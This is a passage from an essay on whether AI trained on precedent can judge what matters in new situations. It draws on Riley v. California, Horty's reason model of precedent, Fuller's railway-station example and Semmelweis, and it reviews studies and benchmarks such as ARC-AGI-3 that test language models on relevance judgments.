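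In June 2014, in Riley v. California, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court sided with Riley. According to the docket, the Supreme Court's *No. 13-132*, seven of them joined Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion and Samuel Alito wrote separately. The opinion returned to the purpose of the exception for arrests. According to Justia's *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court reasoned that data on a phone cannot hurt an officer or help a prisoner escape, and it saw little sign that accomplices often erased phones remotely. Searching a phone also meant a much greater loss of privacy, since the best-selling smartphone of the time could hold millions of pages of text.

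The government argued that searching a phone's data was materially indistinguishable from searching physical objects. Roberts replied that this was like calling a horse ride "materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2014). Both get someone from one place to another, but they have little else in common.

The government also proposed narrower rules. Faegre Drinker (2014) reports that the Court rejected them, partly because police need clear instructions. One rule, which amounted to recombination, would have let police look at anything on a phone that had an equivalent before phones. They could look at photographs, for example, because they could always look at a photograph in a wallet. Roberts objected that being allowed to look at a few snapshots in a wallet does not justify searching thousands of pictures. Courts would also have to decide,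 without an answer in the old cases, whether an email is the equivalent of a letter.

Alito agreed with the result but pointed out that it has odd consequences. For example, police can read the list of calls on a printed phone bill in an arrested man's pocket without a warrant, but they need one to read the same list on his phone. He accepted the rule because he saw no workable alternative.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can say that the Court had a suitable precedent. Roberts observed that searching a phone would typically reveal more than the most thorough search of a house, and Chimel had already protected the house. That comparison describes the phone well, but the phone was also an object in a pocket, and Robinson covered those. The Court had to decide whether an item's location or its contents mattered more, and the two had rarely conflicted before phones.

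### The law of the horse

Lawyers had already argued about whether computers raise new legal questions. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference that a course on the law of cyberspace made as little sense as one on the law of the horse. Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and the care vets owe horses, but he argued that students understand these cases best by learning the general law of contracts, injuries and professional duties. He advised lawyers to get the general rules right, for example on intellectual property, and then apply them to computer networks.

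Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, answered him in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). One of his examples was a law against selling pornography to children. In a shop, such a law puts little burden on anyone, because the seller can see roughly how old a customer is. Online, the seller can't see the customer, so if the law stays the same, either children can buy freely or every adult has to prove his age. Someone has to choose between these or find another way, such as software that identifies the user as a child. In a shop, nobody had to weigh the protection of children against the anonymity of adults, because sellers always saw their customers.

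Easterbrook was probably right about most disputes. Someone who pays for a camera online and receives a brick has a complaint that any nineteenth-century judge would understand. In Lessig's examples, the old rules relied on an unwritten assumption, such as that a shopkeeper can see the customer. Neither man tried to count how often this happens, but Lessig's view does not depend on the count, since even a rare failure matters if people apply the old rule without noticing that its assumption no longer holds.

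### When an earlier decision binds

The philosopher John Horty's reason model is a formal account of when a precedent settles a new case and when it leaves the judge free. It starts from factors, which are features that favour one side or the other. A decision records the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is one or more of the factors favouring it. The decision establishes that this reason outweighs all the opposing factors in that case taken together, and later judges must not contradict that ranking.

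Let *X* be the factors in the precedent and *Y* those in the new case. A minus sign marks the factors against the side that won the precedent, and *r* is the reason for that decision. The precedent binds if

$$r \subseteq Y \quad \text{and} \quad Y^- \subseteq X^-$$

The reason for the earlier decision must be present again, and the other side must have no factors it lacked before. If both conditions hold, deciding the other way would imply that factors that were too weak the first time are now strong enough.

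Suppose a museum has to decide who may take photographs. The first request comes from a student who needs the pictures for her studies and won't use a flash, but the gallery is crowded. The museum says yes, because of her studies.

| Later request | In favour | Against | Effect of the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | studies | crowded | the museum must say yes |
| 2 | studies, no flash | nothing | the museum must say yes |
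| 3 | no flash | crowded | free, because the old reason is missing |
| 4 | studies, no flash | tripod | free, because the tripod is a new factor |

In request 4, the museum can say yes or no without contradicting itself, because it has ranked studies above a crowd but has never ranked anything against a tripod. If it says no, it establishes that a tripod outweighs the combination of studies and no flash. Under the model, later decisions must be consistent with whichever answer it gives.

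Riley fits the same pattern. In Robinson, the factor in favour of the search was that the packet was on an arrested man, and the factor against it was a brief intrusion into his pocket. Searching a smartphone also exposes a huge private record, which weighs against the search, so Robinson did not bind the Court. The model explains why the judges could decide as they did, but somebody first has to list the private record as a factor. In 2011, judges in California decided that the amount of data did not exempt the phone from the old rule. Similarly, in the museum example, people may not think of tripods until a visitor trips over one.

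The result also depends on how broadly someone describes a case. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) gives the example of two parents who want to respect each other's decisions. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Her mother lets her have ice cream because she behaved at home, although she misbehaved at school. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks his father for ice cream. If his father compares individual acts, Emma's case doesn't settle how to rank bed-making against interrupting, so he can decide either way. If he compares behaviour at home and at school, the two cases are the same, so Max gets ice cream too.

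Canavotto and Horty think that the broader categories carry authority, at least when the parents used them in their reasons. Trevor Bench-Capon, who also studies models of legal argument, objects that in the trade-secret cases where much of this work began, such categories came from analysts and were never part of the law. Either way, the result depends largely on how broad the chosen categories are. For example, the phone and the cigarette packet were the same case if both are described as objects found on an arrested person.

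Judges can also redescribe the old case. Mullins, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, examines what he calls restrictive reinterpretation, in which a court avoids a precedent by making it depend on facts the earlier court did not give as reasons. The museum might say afterwards that it allowed the first photographs only because the student came on a weekday. Mullins argues that this threatens the line the reason model draws between distinguishing a precedent and changing its rule. If later judges can revise what the weights were attached to, that also weakens the idea that past decisions contain fixed weights.

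### Tests of language models on legal precedents

Lawyers distinguish a precedent when they argue that it does not apply because the new case differs in an important way. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell important differences from unimportant ones. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases, gave each case four factors, and told the models which side each factor favoured.

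The models first had to list the differences that might weaken the comparison. For example, the company that won in the precedent had kept its recipe in a safe, while the company in the new case has no safe. All six models did this perfectly.

Next the models had to judge how much one such difference mattered. If the new company made every employee sign a promise of secrecy, its lawyer can play down the missing safe, because the promise also shows that the company tried to protect its recipe. The models received a chart linking each factor to broader concerns like this. The five models that reason before answering got between 65 and 92 per cent of these problems right, and GPT-5 did best.

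Finally, the models had to find all the differences that a lawyer could stress and an opponent could not play down. Here the reasoning models scored between 11 and 34 per cent, and the only model without extended reasoning scored 0. They also tended to write more when they got the answer wrong.

The scores are low partly because an answer counted only if it contained exactly the right set. A program computed the right answers from formal rules, so the test measures how well models follow those rules on a chart, which is quite different from arguing before a judge. The more important limit for the sufficiency claim is that the models received a finished list of factors, so a model could score 100 per cent and still overlook a relevant feature, such as a tripod, that nobody had listed for it.

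A court can also overrule a precedent. If it does so because it has changed its mind about what matters, the ruling is a second-order precedent. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could name the overruled cases after reading the later decision. Gemini-Pro named them correctly for 73 per cent of 236 decisions and GPT-5 for 71 per cent. Some of the wrong answers were cases that the decision mentioned but did not overrule, and a few were cases that it did not mention.

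*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested how much weight GPT-4o gives to different features of a case. Posner and Saran gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. In an earlier version of the experiment, students had reacted the same way, while professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. One possible explanation is that judges write about precedent in their opinions and rarely mention sympathy, so a model that learns what matters from those opinions learns the reasons judges give. It is debatable whether this makes it a worse judge, since many people would prefer judges to ignore how likeable a defendant is.

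### Uses that nobody can list

In the ventilator and phone cases, a few known features that usually occur together no longer did. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) argue more generally, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, that nobody can list in advance which features of a thing might come to matter. They use the term "affordances" for what a thing offers a particular creature with a particular aim. A chair offers a person a seat and a cat something to climb.

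One of their examples is a robot that has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. The block has hard, sharp corners that would crack a coconut. But corners never mattered for holding down paper, so the robot has no reason to look for them. Even if it bumps into one by chance, it still has to recognize that a sharp corner is useful for opening coconuts.

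The argument can be put in steps.

1. What an object can be used for depends on aims and surroundings, so its uses have no definite number.
2. One use does not imply another. From the fact that an engine block holds down paper, nobody can deduce that it opens coconuts.
3. So no rule can produce a complete list of uses.
4. An algorithm can only work with possibilities that its design and its data fix in advance.
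5. So an algorithm cannot discover really new uses, as living things do.

The third step is weaker than it looks. Any use that people can describe in English is a string of letters and spaces, and a computer can go through all such strings in order. "Crack the coconut on the sharp corner of the engine block" has 57 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are

$$27^{57} \approx 4 \times 10^{81}$$

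strings of that length, and this sentence is one of them. The list exists, but it is useless, because nearly everything on it is gibberish and nothing marks the entries that work. Gowers describes the same trouble for proofs.

A language model gives higher probability to strings that resemble what people write, rather than going through the list. People have written about smashing coconuts on rocks and about the shape of engine blocks, so a current model will probably suggest the corner, although the example may also be in its training data. The fifth step therefore seems too strong, at least for uses that familiar words can describe. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have a stronger case about the aim. The corner matters only to someone who wants to open a coconut, and the robot in their example has that aim because its designer does. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot how to open a coconut supplies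 the aim. By contrast, nobody gave Beecher's committee its question from outside. It arose because doctors and families had to do something about the patients in front of them.

### Imagined precedents

The strongest reply to the whole objection is that the record includes imagined cases as well as real ones, and imagined cases can also teach people what to look for. Novelists and philosophers separate features that nobody has yet seen apart, so a system that has learned from their texts may have encountered an example of A without B long before one occurred in reality.

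The ventilator case is a good test because writers had been separating mind and body for centuries. Thomas Aquinas taught that an embryo first has only the kind of soul that plants have and receives a rational soul later, so he could describe a living human body without a mind. In 1694, John Locke imagined a prince's mind, with all its memories, entering a cobbler's body. In Edgar Allan Poe's story about M. Valdemar (1845), a hypnotized man stops breathing, announces that he is dead and remains in that state for months. In Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1942), a scientist keeps a brain alive after its owner's body has died.

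Fiction even anticipated the worry about organs. In Larry Niven's 1967 story "The Jigsaw Man", the state takes organs from executed criminals, and voters extend the death penalty to ever smaller offences to keep up the supply. The story gives readers a reason to ask whether people who need organs should have a say in who counts as dead. The Harvard committee guarded against this by recommending that the doctors who declare a patient dead take no part in a later transplant.

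This supports the selection claim. Someone who knew these texts in 1950 and heard about the ventilator could have seen that a patient's heart might keep beating after the mind was gone, and that it would matter which of them makes a person alive. The texts would have helped her much less in deciding how much weight to give each. Locke says that the cobbler's body with the prince's memories is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler, because a man's identity lies in the continued life of his body. On this view, the person on the ventilator is gone but the man is still there. That doesn't settle which of the two a doctor should go by when deciding whether to sign the death certificate.

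Fiction and philosophy add the equation's missing cases with A alone, but some authors score them 10 and others 0. A system that averages these scores will arrive at 5 again, this time because people disagree. It could do better by looking at the authors' reasons, but then it has to judge which reasons are good. Imagined cases are also limited as evidence because the writer decides how they turn out. Valdemar speaks because Poe wanted him to, so a reader can learn something about Poe from the story, but not whether the mind can outlast the breath.

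Asking a current model about the ventilator can't test this reply, because its training data includes the Harvard report and half a century of argument about it. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts written before there were patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains had stopped. Researchers would give it a description of the machine and of one such patient, with no hint that his status is in doubt, and check whether its response raises the question of whether he is alive.

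## Can precedent also teach how to decide what matters?

A model trained only on texts from before the ventilator would have no record of a patient whose heart kept beating after his brain had died, but it would have many records of people changing their minds about what matters. These second-order precedents give defenders of the sufficiency claim one more reply. Even if no earlier case settles which features count in a new situation, earlier cases may show how people decided such questions, and a system could learn those methods and recombine them too.

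One method is to compare outcomes. In 1846, 11.4 per cent of the women in the first maternity ward of the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever, compared with 2.7 per cent in the second, according to the philosopher Carl Hempel. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis first looked for an explanation in crowding, diet and the route of the priest who visited the dying. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Doctors and students came to the first ward straight from dissecting corpses, while the midwives in the second ward did no dissections. Semmelweis made the doctors and students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and by 1848 both wards had a death rate of about 1.3 per cent. He had learned to treat what a doctor's hands had touched earlier in the day as relevant.

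People also learn what matters by consulting those affected. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS objected that some drug trials barred participants from taking other medicines, including those that protected them against a deadly pneumonia. Researchers saw other medicines mainly as a source of blurred results. After activists argued with them, many researchers accepted that patients should not have to choose between a trial and protection from pneumonia.

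Judges often ask what an old rule was for, as the US Supreme Court did when it decided whether police needed a warrant to search Riley's phone. This is probably the most general of the three methods, because nearly every rule or habit has some purpose.

### What was the rule for?

In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a late train sits upright on a bench at three in the morning, and a policeman hears him snoring. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and lain down for the night, but the policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. By the wording of the law, only the passenger is guilty. Most people would rather fine the man with the blanket, because they assume lawmakers wanted to stop people from using the station as a bedroom.

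The law mentions only sleep, but once a judge considers its purpose, the blanket and pillow matter a great deal and sleep hardly matters. So the method can pick out relevant features that nobody had listed, as the selection claim requires.

Now suppose a company puts lockable capsules in the station and rents them to travellers by the hour. The law could have had any of these purposes:

| Purpose of the law | Dozing passenger | Man with blanket | Traveller in a capsule |
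|---|---|---|---|
| Keep benches free for travellers | allow | forbid | allow |
| Keep people from lodging in the station | allow | forbid | forbid |
| Protect sleepers from thieves | forbid | forbid | allow |

The first two purposes give the same result for both of Fuller's men, so a judge who has decided those cases still doesn't know which purpose she was serving. The purposes are confounded, just as features can be. The capsule is the first case where they give different results, so she has to decide whether benches or lodging mattered.

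She can look for more evidence. If lawmakers complained in their debates that travellers could not find a seat, that supports the first purpose. But lawmakers often vote for the same words for different reasons, and a judge may also think an old purpose is no longer worth serving.

How far the method works therefore depends on whether the purposes support the same answer in the new case. In Riley they did, since reading a phone served neither of the two reasons for searching an arrested man. A declaration of death, by contrast, lets doctors stop treatment, relatives hold a funeral and heirs inherit. Until ventilators came into use, a single moment had served all these purposes.

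### Which change of mind to copy

Records of how people revised what matters can also conflict. Suppose someone wears glasses that film everything she looks at, and people on the train feel uneasy. When restaurants banned smoking, people had come to see that they had given too little weight to what bystanders suffered. When women began to wear trousers in public, many bystanders felt uneasy, but people later concluded that this unease should not have counted. The passengers' unease deserves more weight if we follow the smoking example and less if we follow the trousers example.

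To choose between the examples, someone has to decide whether being filmed is more like breathing smoke or more like seeing unfamiliar clothes. This is itself a relevance judgment, so the reply seems to lead to a regress:

1. Precedents about the features of a new situation sometimes leave open which of them matter.
2. A judge can then turn to cases in which people changed their minds about what matters.
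3. Those cases point in different directions, so she has to choose the ones that resemble hers in the right respects.
4. Deciding which respects are the right ones means deciding which features matter.
5. If she settles this by precedent as well, she is back at the second step, with the same difficulty one level up.

Immanuel Kant described a similar regress in 1781, in which a rule for applying rules also takes judgment to apply. He concluded that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it as a set of instructions, and that a physician may know every rule of medicine and still apply one wrongly. But he thought examples sharpen judgment, and compared them to the frame in which a toddler learns to walk.

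People sometimes judge new situations well, so the regress must end in something other than looking up another precedent. A defender of the sufficiency claim can accept this and say that a system trained on text could acquire whatever ends the regress. Whether that is plausible depends on what ends it.

### Habit and stakes

One answer is that precedent can teach this by training habits. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there must be a way of following a rule without interpreting it, because every interpretation would need another. He imagined a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. An explanation would not help this person much, because they could also misread any gesture used in it. Other people have learned to look the right way without first consulting a rule about pointing.

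This fits language models well. A trained network never enters the chain, because it computes its answer with a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word. If its training text contained thousands of accounts like that of Semmelweis, it may have acquired a habit of considering what the old rule was for, or who else would be harmed, without having to look up earlier cases where people did so.

But habit ends the chain as smoothly in the wrong place as in the right one. The people in Luchins's water-jar experiment kept using the long method without sensing that anything was wrong, and models gave the familiar answers to altered puzzles with full explanations. So people and models that rely on habit also need some way to notice when it doesn't fit.

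Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025) propose such a way in *From Representation to Enactment*, their account of how translators work. Translators mostly rely on practised routines and turn to deliberate thought when those routines aren't enough. They think feeling contributes by making whatever sustains the translator's activity stand out. They don't test whether translators' feelings pick out the right words, but their theoretical account connects habit with the idea that relevance depends on having something at stake.

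Dreyfus held that people have bodies, needs and projects, so a situation already looks inviting or threatening to them, rather than like a set of neutral facts whose importance they must work out. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote more bluntly in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Jaeger and colleagues trace this difference between people and computers to life itself. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it before anybody has stated a rule.

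This is the best argument from stakes because it shows where questions about why something matters can stop. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive, and we need no further precedent to explain why.

But having something at stake doesn't guarantee good judgment. A shipwrecked sailor cares intensely about water, yet his thirst draws him to seawater as well as rainwater. Stakes can also distort judgment, which is why courts exclude judges who stand to gain from a case. And the need to stay alive is too coarse a guide for deciding whether a phone is like a cigarette packet.

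Haugeland's later work contains a reply. He thought a good judge or scientist has a stake in the standards of her practice, so she refuses to dismiss a result that should be impossible. This fits the cases at issue better, but it weakens the argument from biology. If the stake that matters is a commitment to getting things right, it is less clear that only living things could have it. Someone could object that training merely gives a model its developers' standards, but a law student also gets her standards from her teachers, at least at first.

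### Trying things out and asking people

Feedback from the environment can end the chain even for a judge who starts with the wrong idea of what matters. Semmelweis had women give birth lying on their sides, and he persuaded the priest to take a roundabout route without ringing his bell. Neither changed the death rate. He could see from the death rate when he was wrong, so he didn't need a theory of which possible causes were worth considering.

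This worked, as it did with the cheap plumber, because everyone agreed on what a bad result was. But no experiment with the glasses can show how much the passengers' unease should matter, and no later event could have shown the Harvard committee whether its patients had been dead. Feedback is also often slow, and women died while Semmelweis tested the wrong ideas.

Asking people works better for questions about what ought to count, because those who bear the consequences know things that nobody else does. The passengers can say whether they mind being filmed or only find the glasses odd, and someone needs to know that to choose between the two examples. A language model can easily ask because it is already talking to somebody. If it asks, its borrowed sense of what matters doesn't depend only on what people wrote before its training ended.

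The main difficulty is deciding whom to ask and what to ask them. The school that moved its exam to pupils' homes could have sent a questionnaire about internet connections and never heard about noise. An open question such as "What could go wrong at your home?" would have worked better. But open questions don't help when the answers conflict, as those of the woman with the glasses and the other passengers probably will, and the patient on the ventilator can't answer.

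### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can find out what matters from feedback alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which objects are important or how to complete a level.

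The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Like Chollet's first ARC puzzles, the games rely only on notions that nearly everybody has. The first level of each game is easy so that players can learn the basics, and later levels combine what they learned earlier.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If *h* is the number that a typical successful human tester needed for a level on first meeting it, and *a* is the number the AI system needed, the system's score for the level is

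$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. The testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so finishing every level just before the cutoff would earn about 4 per cent.

| | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
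| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The March score was the best at release and means the model failed to finish most levels. The July score comes from ARC Prize's announcement about Claude Opus 5. A system could score 62.7 per cent, as Astra did, by finishing every level with about a quarter more actions than the human baseline, or by doing some levels well and failing others.

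ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two September scores come from the same model. They differ because of the harness. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and it lost sight of the oldest moves once the record grew too long. After OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent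 with it.

The effect makes sense if we find out what matters mostly by ruling things out. If Semmelweis had kept a list of everything he did but forgotten his reasons, he would have had to work out again why the priest no longer rang his bell.

Astra's notes also show what it treated as important. In one game it reduced a screen of 4,096 cells to the turn number, its position and direction, and the fact that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize reports that, with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

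ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two of ten testers completed each one. The average tester did much worse, and OpenAI estimates the average human score on the public games at 48 per cent.

Practice on similar games may also explain part of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark, and ARC's designers believe something like this happened with the two earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle without being given the code. To make this harder, the designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. Still, a model that has practised on many invented games has more precedents for a new one.

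The results support the claim that recombining familiar parts is enough. In March, a system trained on text would have been lost in these games if nobody told it which features to look at. By September, a model could work out the rules of unfamiliar games and find the goal with fewer actions than most people. It did so with familiar parts, because the designers made later levels hard by combining earlier lessons.

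But people designed the games to be winnable, and this limits what the scores can show about the regress. The model's instructions include "Your goal is to win," so the player has to discover what counts as winning, but not whether winning is what matters. When she finishes a level, the game moves on to the next, so she knows that her guesses about the important features were good enough. The designers also dropped any game that fewer than two of ten people could complete, so the remaining games are ones in which ordinary human guesses about what matters turn out to be right.

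ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. The benchmark can hardly show whether the new model is better at finding out what matters, because its predecessor already scored 99.9 per cent.

### Judging relevance without a winning screen

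Outside games, a system often has to judge relevance without any signal that it has succeeded. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a question that a model can answer in one go. The model plays a city guide and gets a list of ten facts, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and trains are running late. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route. The visitor then asks to take a train to the museum after the library, so the delays, which didn't affect the walk, now matter.

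OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 53.6 out of 60 points over five attempts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41.0 and several small open models scored close to zero. Oka cautiously concludes that some models may be acquiring the ability to give meaningful and stable answers to the frame problem.

The test is too weak to support much. Dennett's robots failed because they had to find the fact about the bomb among everything they knew, but this test supplies only ten facts. It has one question about the frame problem, and no people answered it for comparison. The question includes no map, so nobody can tell whether the unsafe building is on the way. The only judge was ChatGPT-4o, which was also one of the 13 models and systems tested and gave itself a score of 47.0.

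Finding relevant facts in a large collection of documents is closer to the original problem. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called R3Con and illustrates it with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to count and identify the people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. One cutting reports an unknown corpse tied to the helm of a ship. Nothing in the cutting links the corpse to Dracula, but the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, and other entries describe a tall, thin, pale man on board who is not one of the crew.

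R3Con therefore judges each document more than once. Let *T* be the question, $D_k$ a document and $R_k^{(i)}$ the summary of what that document contributes after round *i*. Then

$$R_k^{(i)} = f\big(T,\ D_k,\ \{R_j^{(i-1)} : j \neq k\}\big)$$

where *f* stands for a language model's answer. In the second round, the model reads the newspaper cutting again together with the summaries of all the other documents, and now recognizes the corpse as the captain. It does not see its own earlier summary of the cutting, which might lead it to repeat a first impression. In this way later reading can correct an early relevance judgment, which a system that reads everything once cannot do.

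On two collections of questions about large sets of documents, R3Con's accuracy was 19.9 and 8.4 percentage points higher than that of the best of nine rival systems. With a model of 4 or 9 billion parameters, it also outperformed rivals that used a 35-billion-parameter model. It was the only system that found all 13 victims in the Dracula example.

Theologitis and colleagues take their principles from the same theory of relevance as Jaeger and colleagues, and stress that what is relevant depends on the task. In their system, the user sets the task, and here the user has already named Dracula as the killer and asked for indirect victims as well. The ship's captain had a harder problem, because his log was full of disappearances but he had no reason to ask about a vampire.

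Problems are harder still when nobody can check the answer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models reason about 30 problems. Ten were well-structured, with a clear goal and a known way to reach it. Another ten were ill-structured, with a goal open to interpretation, and the rest were in between. People solved them while thinking aloud, which gave 1,346 transcripts, and fifteen models each solved every problem once. GPT-4.1 then looked in each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or questioning one's own ability, and scored each element from 0 to 2.

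On average, the models checked their steps more than people did. But they did so much less on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, whereas people checked about as much on both. People also kept better track of their goals and their own limits when problems became less clear, and models did the opposite:

| Change from well-structured to ill-structured problems | People | Models |
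|---|---|---|
| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge and ability | +0.11 | −0.16 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves where an answer can be recomputed, because developers train them on problems with verifiable answers. If they are right, this is a serious weakness for judging new situations, since models stop checking themselves when habit is least reliable. The evidence is limited, though, because people leave out steps when they speak, a model's written reasoning may not match what the network does, and the comparison included only open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

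Li and colleagues also found that models usually start working towards a solution straight away, while successful attempts more often start by picking out the relevant features of the problem. So they wrote advice for each type of problem, based on the pattern of successful attempts, and gave it to the models. For a dilemma, the advice is to ask which values conflict, then how one could resolve the conflict, and then what would follow from each option. With this advice, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points in accuracy across the ill-structured problems, with the largest gain, 18.8 points, on dilemmas. The five weakest models did slightly worse on average.

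This comes closest to testing the second-order reply, because the advice is a method, drawn from earlier successes, for deciding what matters. But the gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret. Dilemmas have no official answers, so a judge model compared the responses with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the advice. Some of the gain may mean only that the models had learned to answer more like Claude.

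The advice also has to match the type of problem. Another model, o4-mini, had already sorted the problems into types, so a model that faced a dilemma got the advice for dilemmas. In 1967 a careful reader could easily have classified "Is this patient dead?" as a diagnosis, since doctors had always answered it by examining the body. The advice for a diagnosis would not have included asking which values were in conflict.
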